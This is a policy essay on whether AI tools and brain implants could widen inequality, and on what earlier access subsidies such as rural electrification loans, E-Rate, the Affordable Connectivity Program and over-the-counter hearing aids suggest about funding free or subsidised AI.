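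AI users can switch models in seconds without having to remove anything, so Sparrow's argument applies to AI only through price. He observed that the price of the most advanced consumer electronics stays roughly constant, although the price of any given feature falls. The cost of running record-setting AI models has instead been rising, which is worse for people on fixed budgets. Barr raises the possibility that workers with the most expensive models will outcompete those with basic ones. To find out, researchers would have to measure how much more people get done with the newest model than with a year-old one, since higher benchmark scores alone don't establish that.

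### Cheap tools and unequal pay

Michele Loi of the University of Minho in Portugal argued in the Hastings Center's *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* (2015) that equal access to cognitive enhancement might not produce equal pay. He compared enhancement with information technology, which became cheap enough for almost everyone. Computers greatly increased the output of creative and highly specialised workers. They also replaced many routine office workers, who had to look for low-paid work such as cleaning or food preparation, where computers were of little use.

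Suppose a town has ten tax advisers with 50 clients each. A cheap tool lets each of them serve 100 clients, and all ten buy it. If the town still has only 500 clients, five advisers can do all the work. Most clients will choose the best five, whose incomes could double while the other five lose their business. This is a small winner-take-all market, in which a modest difference in quality leads to a large difference in income. If lower fees attract another 500 clients, all ten advisers stay busy.

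Barr notes that spreadsheets took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive. But he thinks the internet probably increased inequality, because it helped people in information-intensive jobs, such as accountants, more than it helped construction workers.

The trials in which AI helped weaker performers most partly counter Loi's argument. If the tool made all ten tax advisers about equally good, clients would have no reason to prefer the best five. They might choose the cheapest instead, in which case the advisers' incomes would become more equal but lower, and clients would gain the most.

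AI is also unlikely to divide workers in quite the way computers did. It can now do much of the specialised work that Loi thought was safe, and Barr suggests that it could harm young graduates whose skills are easy to replicate. A plumber might do better than a junior analyst, which would reduce one existing inequality, but plumbers' pay would depend on customers still having money to spend. Loi warned that the economy could stall if too many people lost well-paid jobs.

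*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) presents a model in which retraining, a common answer to this problem, doesn't narrow the wage gap between workers whom AI complements and workers whom it can replace. During the transition to widespread AI, the ratio between their wages rises as AI improves and doesn't depend on how many workers are in each group. Someone who retrained successfully would still move to the better-paid group. In one version of the model, the ratio eventually stabilises at a new level, so the redistribution of income is permanent.

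Loi was writing about drugs and other biomedical enhancements, but his argument fits AI better because AI can produce larger gains. A pill that made people 10% more productive would let ten workers do the job of eleven, while an AI agent can sometimes let one person do the job of several. Economists could test his argument by checking, in occupations where almost everyone has the same tools, whether pay has become more unequal and how many of the weaker performers still have jobs.

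### When people refuse

A lasting divide could also arise because some people don't want an enhancement. In *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, Bognar (2025) sets aside unequal access by imagining a democratic country where genetic enhancements are safe, effective, affordable and perhaps even subsidised by the government. Many citizens refuse them because they distrust scientists, large companies and the government, as many people distrusted the Covid-19 vaccines.

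Better educated people tend to trust scientific institutions more, so they would be more likely to accept augmentation. Over time their families would become healthier, more intelligent and richer, and they would increasingly work with one another. Politicians might gain support by encouraging everyone else to keep refusing. Society would then be divided much as people fear it would be if augmentation were expensive, but lowering the price wouldn't prevent it.

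Distrust of AI would do less lasting damage than distrust of genetic enhancement. A parent's decision about genetic enhancement is final for the child, whereas someone who avoids chatbots for ten years can still start using one. Brain implants are in between, since an adult can change their mind but may have missed the age at which the device works best. But lack of interest keeps many Americans from using chatbots, and if it lasts while the tools become more useful, it could matter more than price.

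### When AI does the work alone

All these arguments depend on people with better tools being able to sell better work. They would no longer be able to if AI could do the whole job more cheaply than any person, even an augmented one. The income would then go mainly to the owners of AI companies, computers and other assets. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's finding that automation can increase wealth inequality because owners of capital receive more of the gains.

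Ownership is spread much less equally than access to chatbots. According to Barr, the richest tenth of American households hold 59% of the country's wealth, and the poorer half hold less than 3%.

Suppose that wages make up 60% of national income and capital income the other 40%. The poorer half of households get a fifth of all wages and 3% of capital income, or 13.2% of national income in total. If AI reduces wages to 40% of national income and the other shares stay the same, the poorer half's share falls to 9.8%. The economy would have to grow by about 35% for them to have as much money as before. That much growth is possible if AI is as productive as this scenario requires, so the poorer half might not become poorer in absolute terms, but they would fall much further behind the richer half.

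The rise in inequality could be temporary. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers several futures in which governments do nothing. In two of them, inequality jumps at first because people own AI very unequally, then falls back towards its earlier level as AI's share of total income shrinks. In others, inequality must rise, and it may overshoot before shortages of physical capital, such as computers and robots, start to limit production.

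Competition between companies with similar models could also pass the gains on to customers through lower prices, though owners of scarce resources such as chips, land or electricity could still earn a lot.

One early sign to look for is the share of national income that goes to wages. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes the share of tasks that AI could do from the share it has taken over, and the gap between them is another sign. The second share can stay well below the first for some time, because companies replace workers only when it is profitable and practical. A wide gap would mean that many people still had jobs that AI could technically do, and that personal access to good tools still mattered for their pay.

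This objection applies to AI alone. A brain implant has to improve a person, who would still have to be cheaper or better than the machine. Free access to the best AI would still help with things like medical advice or learning a language, but someone who owned no shares or property couldn't rely on it to earn a living.

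## Which policies widened access to earlier technologies?

Governments have widened access to new technologies by lending money for power lines, connecting schools and libraries, paying part of people's monthly bills, and letting people buy a device without seeing a professional. Some of these policies mainly helped people who would otherwise have gone without. Others spent most of their money on people who would have paid anyway. A simple formula separates the two:

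cost per extra user = cost per recipient / share of recipients who would otherwise have gone without

If a subsidy costs $300 a year per household and one recipient in ten would otherwise have gone without the technology, each additional household that gains access costs $3,000 a year. The other nine have more money for food or rent, which may be worth paying for but doesn't widen access.

### Loans for rural power lines

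In 1930 only 10% of American farms had electricity, although almost every town did. Private companies expected to earn too little from scattered farms to pay for the lines. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how the Rural Electrification Administration (REA), a federal agency founded in 1935, brought electricity to more farms.

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) lent money for 25 years at 3% interest or less, when similar loans usually cost 6%. It required low electricity prices, which deterred many private companies, so about 90% of the money went to customer-owned cooperatives. Farmers could join one for $5. A typical loan of $230,000 paid for 250 miles of line and about 800 connections. The REA also made five-year loans for wiring homes, because families who couldn't afford wiring couldn't use the new lines.

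The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) provided practical help as well as cheap credit. Its engineers doubled the distance between poles and simplified the hardware, which helped cut the cost of a line from $2,000 to $850 a mile. Other staff drafted a model law for states that had no legal form for electricity cooperatives, trained managers and bookkeepers, and went to farm meetings to explain how to apply.

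By 1940 the new lines served more than 956,000 farms, more than had got electricity in the previous 53 years. Kitchens and Fishback found that the loans raised crop output and slowed the decline in the number of farms, with much smaller effects outside agriculture. They value the low interest rates at 18 to 26% of the $227 million that the REA lent in its first five years, or $43 to $62 per farm (roughly $700 to $1,000 in 2010 dollars). Taxpayers paid less than this suggests, because nearly all the borrowers repaid.

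The Rural Electrification Administration favoured projects near existing lines, where borrowers were more likely to repay, and did not start with the places that were hardest to serve.

A power line doesn't guarantee that poor people will use electricity. Masselus (2024) returned to 41 communities in rural Rwanda up to ten years after the grid reached them. Almost half of the households still had no connection, and electricity consumption was low and had not grown. American farmers could use electricity to pump water, milk cows and warm chicken coops, so a connection helped to pay for itself. Poor households with little electrical equipment have less reason to connect.

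### Schools and libraries

People who can't afford a connection at home may be able to use a shared one. Since the late 1990s, a US programme called E-Rate has paid 20 to 90% of the cost of internet access for schools and libraries, with the largest discounts in poor areas. The money comes from the Universal Service Fund, which is funded by a levy that telecoms companies pass on to their customers.

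The share of American public-school classrooms with internet access rose from 14% in 1996 to 77% in 2000. The federal E-Rate program subsidized internet access for schools during this period, but schools were going online anyway. Goolsbee and Guryan (2006) estimated the subsidy's effect by comparing Californian schools that qualified for different discounts. By the end of the study period, the schools had about 66% more connected classrooms than they would have had without the subsidy, but test scores did not improve.

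The wider effects are less clear. The *NSF Broadband Research 2020 Report* (2021) calls the impact of E-Rate hard to determine. Nobody has a good estimate of how many adults found work or learned to use a computer because a nearby library had internet access.

### Help with monthly bills

Lifeline, which began in 1985, takes $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone or internet bill. Participation ranges from 2% in Montana to 68% in Puerto Rico, and researchers have little idea why. Most large mobile companies don't take part, so people have to find a smaller one that does. The Internet Society also blames lack of awareness, heavy paperwork and poor links with other welfare programmes. One proposal is to let people pay for broadband with their food benefits card, since everyone who gets those benefits already qualifies for Lifeline.

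The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP), which began in January 2022, was much larger. It cut internet bills by up to $30 a month for households with incomes up to twice the poverty line and for some others on welfare programmes. Many companies offered a plan at about that price, so recipients could get internet access for almost nothing. Brattle Group's *Paying for Itself* (2025) puts the yearly cost at $7.3 billion and the number of recipients at 23.3 million.

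Enrolment in the US Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) grew much faster than wired broadband subscriptions. In *The ACP Boosted Rural Adoption and Helped Keep the Subscription Vulnerable Online*, Horrigan (2025) reports that enrolment rose from about 9 million households at the end of 2021, including those in an earlier emergency scheme, to 22.4 million two years later, an increase equal to about a tenth of all American households. Yet the share of homes with a wired broadband subscription rose only from 75.5% to 76.3%.

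In *Can affordable internet increase employment opportunities for low-income workers?*, Galperin, Bar and Chavez Penate (2025) used census surveys to compare eligible and ineligible people before and after the Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) began. The ACP raised the share of eligible people with any internet connection at home by nearly 5 percentage points, but it raised the share with fixed broadband by only about 1 point.

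These are averages over everyone eligible, including those who never signed up. If about 50 million households were eligible, a little under a third were enrolled at a typical moment in 2022 and 2023. The effect on enrollees was then about three times as large, roughly 15 percentage points for any connection and 3 for fixed broadband. About 85% of enrollees would have been online without the subsidy. Even these estimates may be too high, because most ineligible people were already online and had little room to improve while poorer people caught up.

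A government survey gives more favourable results. It found that 22% of recipients had no internet at home before they got the subsidy, and another 25% had only a mobile plan (reported in Pardo, Schachner and colleagues, 2026, *Expanded High-Speed Broadband Internet Access at Home and Student Achievement*). But some of these households would probably have got a connection in those years without the subsidy.

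Supporters reply that finding new customers was never the only aim. *Don't Let ACP Lapse Over the First-Time Subscriber Fallacy* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that the law explicitly let existing subscribers qualify. Horrigan adds that four in ten low-income households with broadband either have lost it at some point because they couldn't pay or find it very hard to afford. Counting people as online or offline misses a family that loses its connection for two months after a job loss. That is a good reason to help existing customers, but it doesn't justify giving the same amount to those who could pay comfortably.

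Providers also kept part of the money. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Reform the ACP*, Comcast had offered poor households a plan for $9.95 a month before the programme. A company that moved a customer from such a plan to a new one at $29.95 kept $20 of the $30 subsidy, and the household saved only $9.95. The institute proposed cutting the subsidy to as little as $10 and letting people choose slower, cheaper plans, which it thought could save up to $3 billion a year.

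Comcast's low-cost plan, which began in 2011, raised broadband use among eligible households by about seven percentage points, according to a study that Galperin and colleagues cite. Comcast at first limited the plan to people who had not recently been customers. This kept the discount from going to existing subscribers, but it also excluded recent customers who had struggled to keep paying. Raising the connection rate was easier in 2011 because far more poor households were still offline.

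Getting people online had mixed results. Galperin and colleagues found that the Affordable Connectivity Program improved employment, especially among women and people with fast home connections, partly by making remote work possible. Pardo and colleagues found slightly lower test scores among poor children in districts where more families took the subsidy. A doubling of take-up was associated with a fall of 0.02 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.05 in reading. This may be because children spent the extra time online on games and videos, but the study could not test that explanation.

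### Did the end of the subsidy reduce broadband use?

The ACP ran out of money in spring 2024. About 30% of participants had told the government that they would drop their service if this happened, but fewer seem to have done so. Pew Charitable Trusts cites a study in which 13% of recipients, or about 3 million households, had cancelled by July. The Benton Institute's *23 Million Americans Navigate Hiked Internet Costs Since the ACP Ended* gives 13% as the share who planned to cancel, so both figures may come from one survey. Broadband Breakfast's *One Year Without the Affordable Connectivity Program* (2025) reports a later Brattle Group estimate of 5 million households. According to AARP, an organisation for older Americans, many others stayed connected by haggling with their provider or putting off other bills.

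The share of households with incomes under $30,000 that subscribed to home broadband was 57% in 2023 and 2024, then fell to 54% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in Telecompetitor's *Youngest, poorest Americans most likely not to have home internet*. Among households with six-figure incomes, the share rose from 92% in 2024 to 94% in 2025.

The timing of the drop fits the end of the subsidy. Pew finished its 2024 survey in June, just as the subsidy ended, and ran the next one from February to June 2025. It surveyed people by web, post and telephone in both years, so a change of method doesn't explain the drop.

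The size of the observed fall, 3 points, is also plausible because it lies between two estimates. The Benton Institute's *Leaving Money on the Table* reports that 33% of households with incomes below $20,000 had enrolled and that 18% of the lowest-income households would cancel. Multiplying these gives an expected fall of about 6 points, but many recipients used the subsidy for a mobile plan, which Pew doesn't count as home broadband. The effect Galperin and colleagues measured on fixed broadband implies a fall of only about 1 point.

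Chance could also have produced the whole drop. Pew interviewed over 5,000 people in 2025. If the low-income group included about 1,000 people that year and the year before, the margin of error on the change is at least 4 points either way. Inflation also made the group below a fixed $30,000 cutoff slightly poorer each year.

The end of the ACP therefore probably caused part of the fall, but Pew's figures don't show how much. The cancellations are better evidence that people lost service. The gap between the poorest and richest groups was already 35 points in 2024, with the subsidy in place, so the end of the subsidy explains little of the 40-point gap in 2025.

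### Hearing aids without a prescription

Until October 2022, Americans could buy a hearing aid only through a professional. A federal rule then let adults with mild to moderate hearing loss buy one in a shop or online. Before the rule, prescription aids cost an average of $4,744 a pair, according to *Within Earshot*, by Garden-Monheit, Ramamurti and Freer. In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 adults with hearing difficulties, described in *Are Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids Affordable, Accessible, and Satisfactory?*, the median price was $150 per over-the-counter aid and $1,560 per prescription aid.

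Use rose much less than the price fell. About 6% of these adults owned an over-the-counter aid, but a third of those owners also had a prescription aid, so over-the-counter aids added only about 4 percentage points to the share with any hearing device. Earbuds that can make speech clearer added 8 points, although they weren't designed mainly as medical devices.

Most buyers still went to a professional. About 72% had a professional assess their hearing, and 56% had help with the initial fitting. Many people still need advice when the law no longer requires it, because they don't feel able to judge their own hearing loss or choose a device.

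Cheaper hearing aids can also be worse. *Is There Incremental Benefit with Incremental Hearing Device Technology* gives a typical price of $800 a pair for models that users can adjust to their hearing, and $100 to $600 for models with fixed settings. In the 2025 survey, satisfied owners of over-the-counter aids had paid about $584 per aid and dissatisfied owners $272, though only 80 people gave a price. *Understanding the Hearing Health Landscape*, from the industry's trade association, HIA, reports that 55% of owners of over-the-counter aids wore them every day, compared with 69% of owners of traditional aids.

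The income gap in hearing aid use had been growing before the rule. *Hearing Aid Use Trends Among Older Adults by Income* (Bessen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covers Americans aged 65 or over. In metropolitan areas, use rose only from 8.7% to 9.3% between 2011 and 2022 among those below the poverty line, but from 11.6% to 17.9% among those with incomes of at least twice the poverty line.

It isn't clear whether the rule has narrowed that gap. Owners of over-the-counter aids have a median household income of $65,500, compared with $77,400 for owners of traditional ones. But they are also much younger, with an average age of 52 instead of 70, and less likely to be retired. Jilla and Jorgensen (2025), in *Hearing Aid Adoption in the OTC Hearing Aid Era*, found that the cheaper aids attracted younger, more cost-sensitive first-time buyers. Neither result gives the share of poor older people who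 now use an aid, which we would need to compare with the earlier figures.

### Who would have gone without?

The table applies the formula from the start of this section. The figures for E-Rate cover only the Californian schools.

| Policy | Share of recipients who would otherwise have gone without | Public cost per extra user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REA loans | Most farms, at least for several years | About $43–62 once, in 1930s dollars |
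| E-Rate | About 40% of connected classrooms | Not known |
| Affordable Connectivity Program | About 13–22% of households | About $1,400–2,400 a year |
| Over-the-counter hearing aids | About two thirds of buyers | Close to zero |

The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) gave a small subsidy, but almost all the people it served lacked electricity. The Affordable Connectivity Program (ACP) gave a larger one, mostly to people who already had internet. Medicare's payments for dialysis and donors' purchases of generic HIV drugs, like the REA's subsidy, went mostly to people who would otherwise have lacked access, since few of the patients could have paid for treatment themselves.

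Income limits can make a subsidy more effective. In the Benton Institute's survey, 18% of the lowest-income households in the Affordable Connectivity Program said they would cancel their internet service without the subsidy, compared with 13% of all recipients. By these figures, spending the same money only on the lowest-income households would have kept about 1.4 times as many households online. But stricter limits bring more paperwork, which already keeps people out of Lifeline.

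The hearing-aid rule cost taxpayers almost nothing, so even a small gain made it good value. But most people with hearing difficulties still had no hearing aid after it took effect. A cheap policy can be good value without doing much to close the gap between rich and poor.

### Free and subsidised AI

Several governments and public universities have begun to pay for AI, mostly for students. These programmes remove different barriers.

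In 2025, California State University agreed to pay about $17 million to give some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities, for 18 months. That is about $22 per person a year, less than a tenth of the price of a personal ChatGPT Plus subscription. The agreement mainly removes the barriers of price and quality tier, because students who can't afford a subscription get the same product as those who can. The price per person is low partly because many of the people covered will hardly use it.

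Estonia's AI Leap programme addresses both the price of AI tools and the skill needed to use them. It began in September 2025 and planned to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils free AI tools in its first year and to train 3,000 teachers to use them in lessons. Estonian schools already had good internet connections, so the programme could concentrate on teaching.

The best evidence of results comes from a World Bank trial in Edo State, Nigeria, in which randomly chosen secondary-school pupils could attend six weeks of after-school sessions with Microsoft's Copilot (De Simone et al., 2025). They used school computers with guidance from teachers, and scored about 0.31 standard deviations higher than other pupils on a test of English, AI knowledge and digital skills. The programme removed the barriers of price, connection and skill together, so the trial can't show which mattered most. The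 other pupils got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the extra teaching time.

South Korea had much less success with AI textbooks that adapted to each pupil, which it introduced in March 2025 after spending about 1.2 trillion won (roughly $850 million) on the project. Teachers and pupils complained about errors, technical faults and extra work, which were bigger barriers than price. In August parliament downgraded the books from official textbooks to optional material, and the number of schools using them roughly halved.

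When Chicago gave poor pupils free fast internet at home, lower-performing pupils became less engaged and did worse at school, according to a study that Pardo and colleagues cite. Giving pupils AI accounts without a teacher's help could have the same effect, especially if they use them to avoid homework.

### A guaranteed supply of AI

Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI programme at the University of Texas law school, proposed a minimum supply of tokens for every American in an essay in Tech Policy Press. Under his "Token Floor", the US Treasury would buy AI use in bulk from certified companies. Everyone would get a monthly allowance to use with any certified model, for tasks such as legal help, translation or business planning. The money would come from a levy on the revenue of large AI companies or from the Universal Service Fund.

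Frazier gives the example of a restaurant owner whose free chatbot stops after five exchanges. OpenAI removed its limit on free text chats the same month, which made that barrier smaller. The Token Floor would now help mainly by giving people access to better models and some work by AI agents. But an allowance of $20 a month would pay for a $100 agent job only once every five months.

Buying every American adult a $20-a-month AI subscription at full price would cost about $65 billion a year, nine times as much as the ACP. Covering only the poorest quarter would cost about $16 billion. At the price per person that California State pays, covering all adults would cost about $6 billion, but a company might not offer that price to people who intended to use AI heavily.

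Little of the money would go to people who already pay for AI. Only about 2.4% of the poorest cardholders and 5% of the richest did in early 2026, although some others have a subscription from their employer. A bigger risk is that people won't use the allowance. Half of American adults don't use chatbots, and most non-users say they aren't interested. If the government paid for each account, it could spend billions on accounts that nobody opened. It would do better to pay for the tokens people use.

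The Universal Service Fund pays for Lifeline and E-Rate, so using its money to give people AI tokens could make it harder for them to get online. A levy on AI companies would avoid this, although they may pass it on to their customers, as telecoms companies do.

A token allowance also doesn't teach people how to use AI. The REA's field staff showed farmers what electricity could do and helped them apply for it. Libraries could do something similar for AI, with public computers and staff who help people check an answer or set up an agent. This might help many people who aren't interested in AI more than a larger allowance would.

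### What implants would need

Governments can lower the price of a brain implant by requiring insurers to cover it, negotiating with the manufacturer, or capping fees, as Hubei province has done for the operation. But access also depends on having enough surgeons, which a subsidy does not provide.

If a surgical team can fit two implants a week for 50 weeks a year, Neuralink's reported plan for 20,000 operations a year would take 200 teams. If an insurer agreed to pay for that many patients when there were only 50 teams, three quarters would still be waiting at the end of the year. Better-off patients could travel to a hospital with a shorter queue or pay privately to skip the wait.

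The REA's approach would suit this problem better than a monthly subsidy. Public money could pay to train surgical teams and equip hospitals in poorer regions, and regulators could encourage standard procedures that take less of a surgeon's time. Patients would also need help with travel and lodging during their weeks of training. Doctors would also have to refer them, which often doesn't happen with cochlear implants even where treatment is free.

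Shops can't sell implants the way they sell hearing aids. The closest equivalent would be letting patients refer themselves for an assessment, which could help those whose doctors know little about implants.

Long-term support needs its own funding. A regulator or insurer could require the manufacturer to put money for each patient into a trust that would survive the company's bankruptcy. The real cost of support is unknown, but if it were, for example, $1,000 a year for 20 years, and the trust earned 3% a year after inflation, the deposit would be about $15,000 per patient. The regulator or insurer could also require the manufacturer to give a third party its designs and software, so that another company could take over repairs. The users of Argus II, an artificial retina whose maker abandoned it, had neither protection.

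### Paying for something that will soon be cheaper

One objection to subsidising AI is that its price is falling so fast that the government could wait. Suppose a certain quality of AI costs $240 per person this year, and the price falls fivefold each year, to $48 and then about $10. A three-year programme that starts now would cost $298 per person in total, while one that starts next year and ends at the same time would cost $58.

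The $240 difference pays for an extra year of use, so the subsidy is worthwhile if that year is worth more than $240 to the person who gets it. It probably isn't for someone with no particular use for AI, but it could be for a student in the last year of school or someone looking for work, because the opportunity may not come again.

Long contracts are a clearer waste of money. A government that agreed to pay $240 a year for three years would spend $720 on something it could have bought for $298 with yearly contracts. It could also give people a fixed budget, which would buy better AI as prices fall. A 25-year loan did make sense for power lines, because they lasted for decades.

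A subsidy can keep prices up. Internet companies designed $30 plans around the Affordable Connectivity Program's $30 discount, and AI companies could design $20 plans around a $20 allowance. Making people pay a small part of the price would give them a reason to choose a cheaper model, but even a small charge would deter some of the poorest. Letting people keep unspent tokens for later months would also give them a reason to choose a cheaper model, without charging them.

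Lock-in is a more serious concern when the government or a school chooses one supplier. Students who spend years with one assistant may keep paying for it after they leave, particularly if it stores their notes and past work. Companies see the value of this and give away products themselves, as OpenAI did in November 2025 when it began offering a free year of ChatGPT Go in India. Frazier's allowance would reduce the problem because people could spend it with any certified company, but they would also need a way to take their files and chat history with them.

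None of these remedies works well for implants. A patient can't switch suppliers without an operation, and may not be able to have a second implant. A public insurer therefore has to agree on the price of replacement parts, software updates and removal before the first operation, while it can still choose a different manufacturer.
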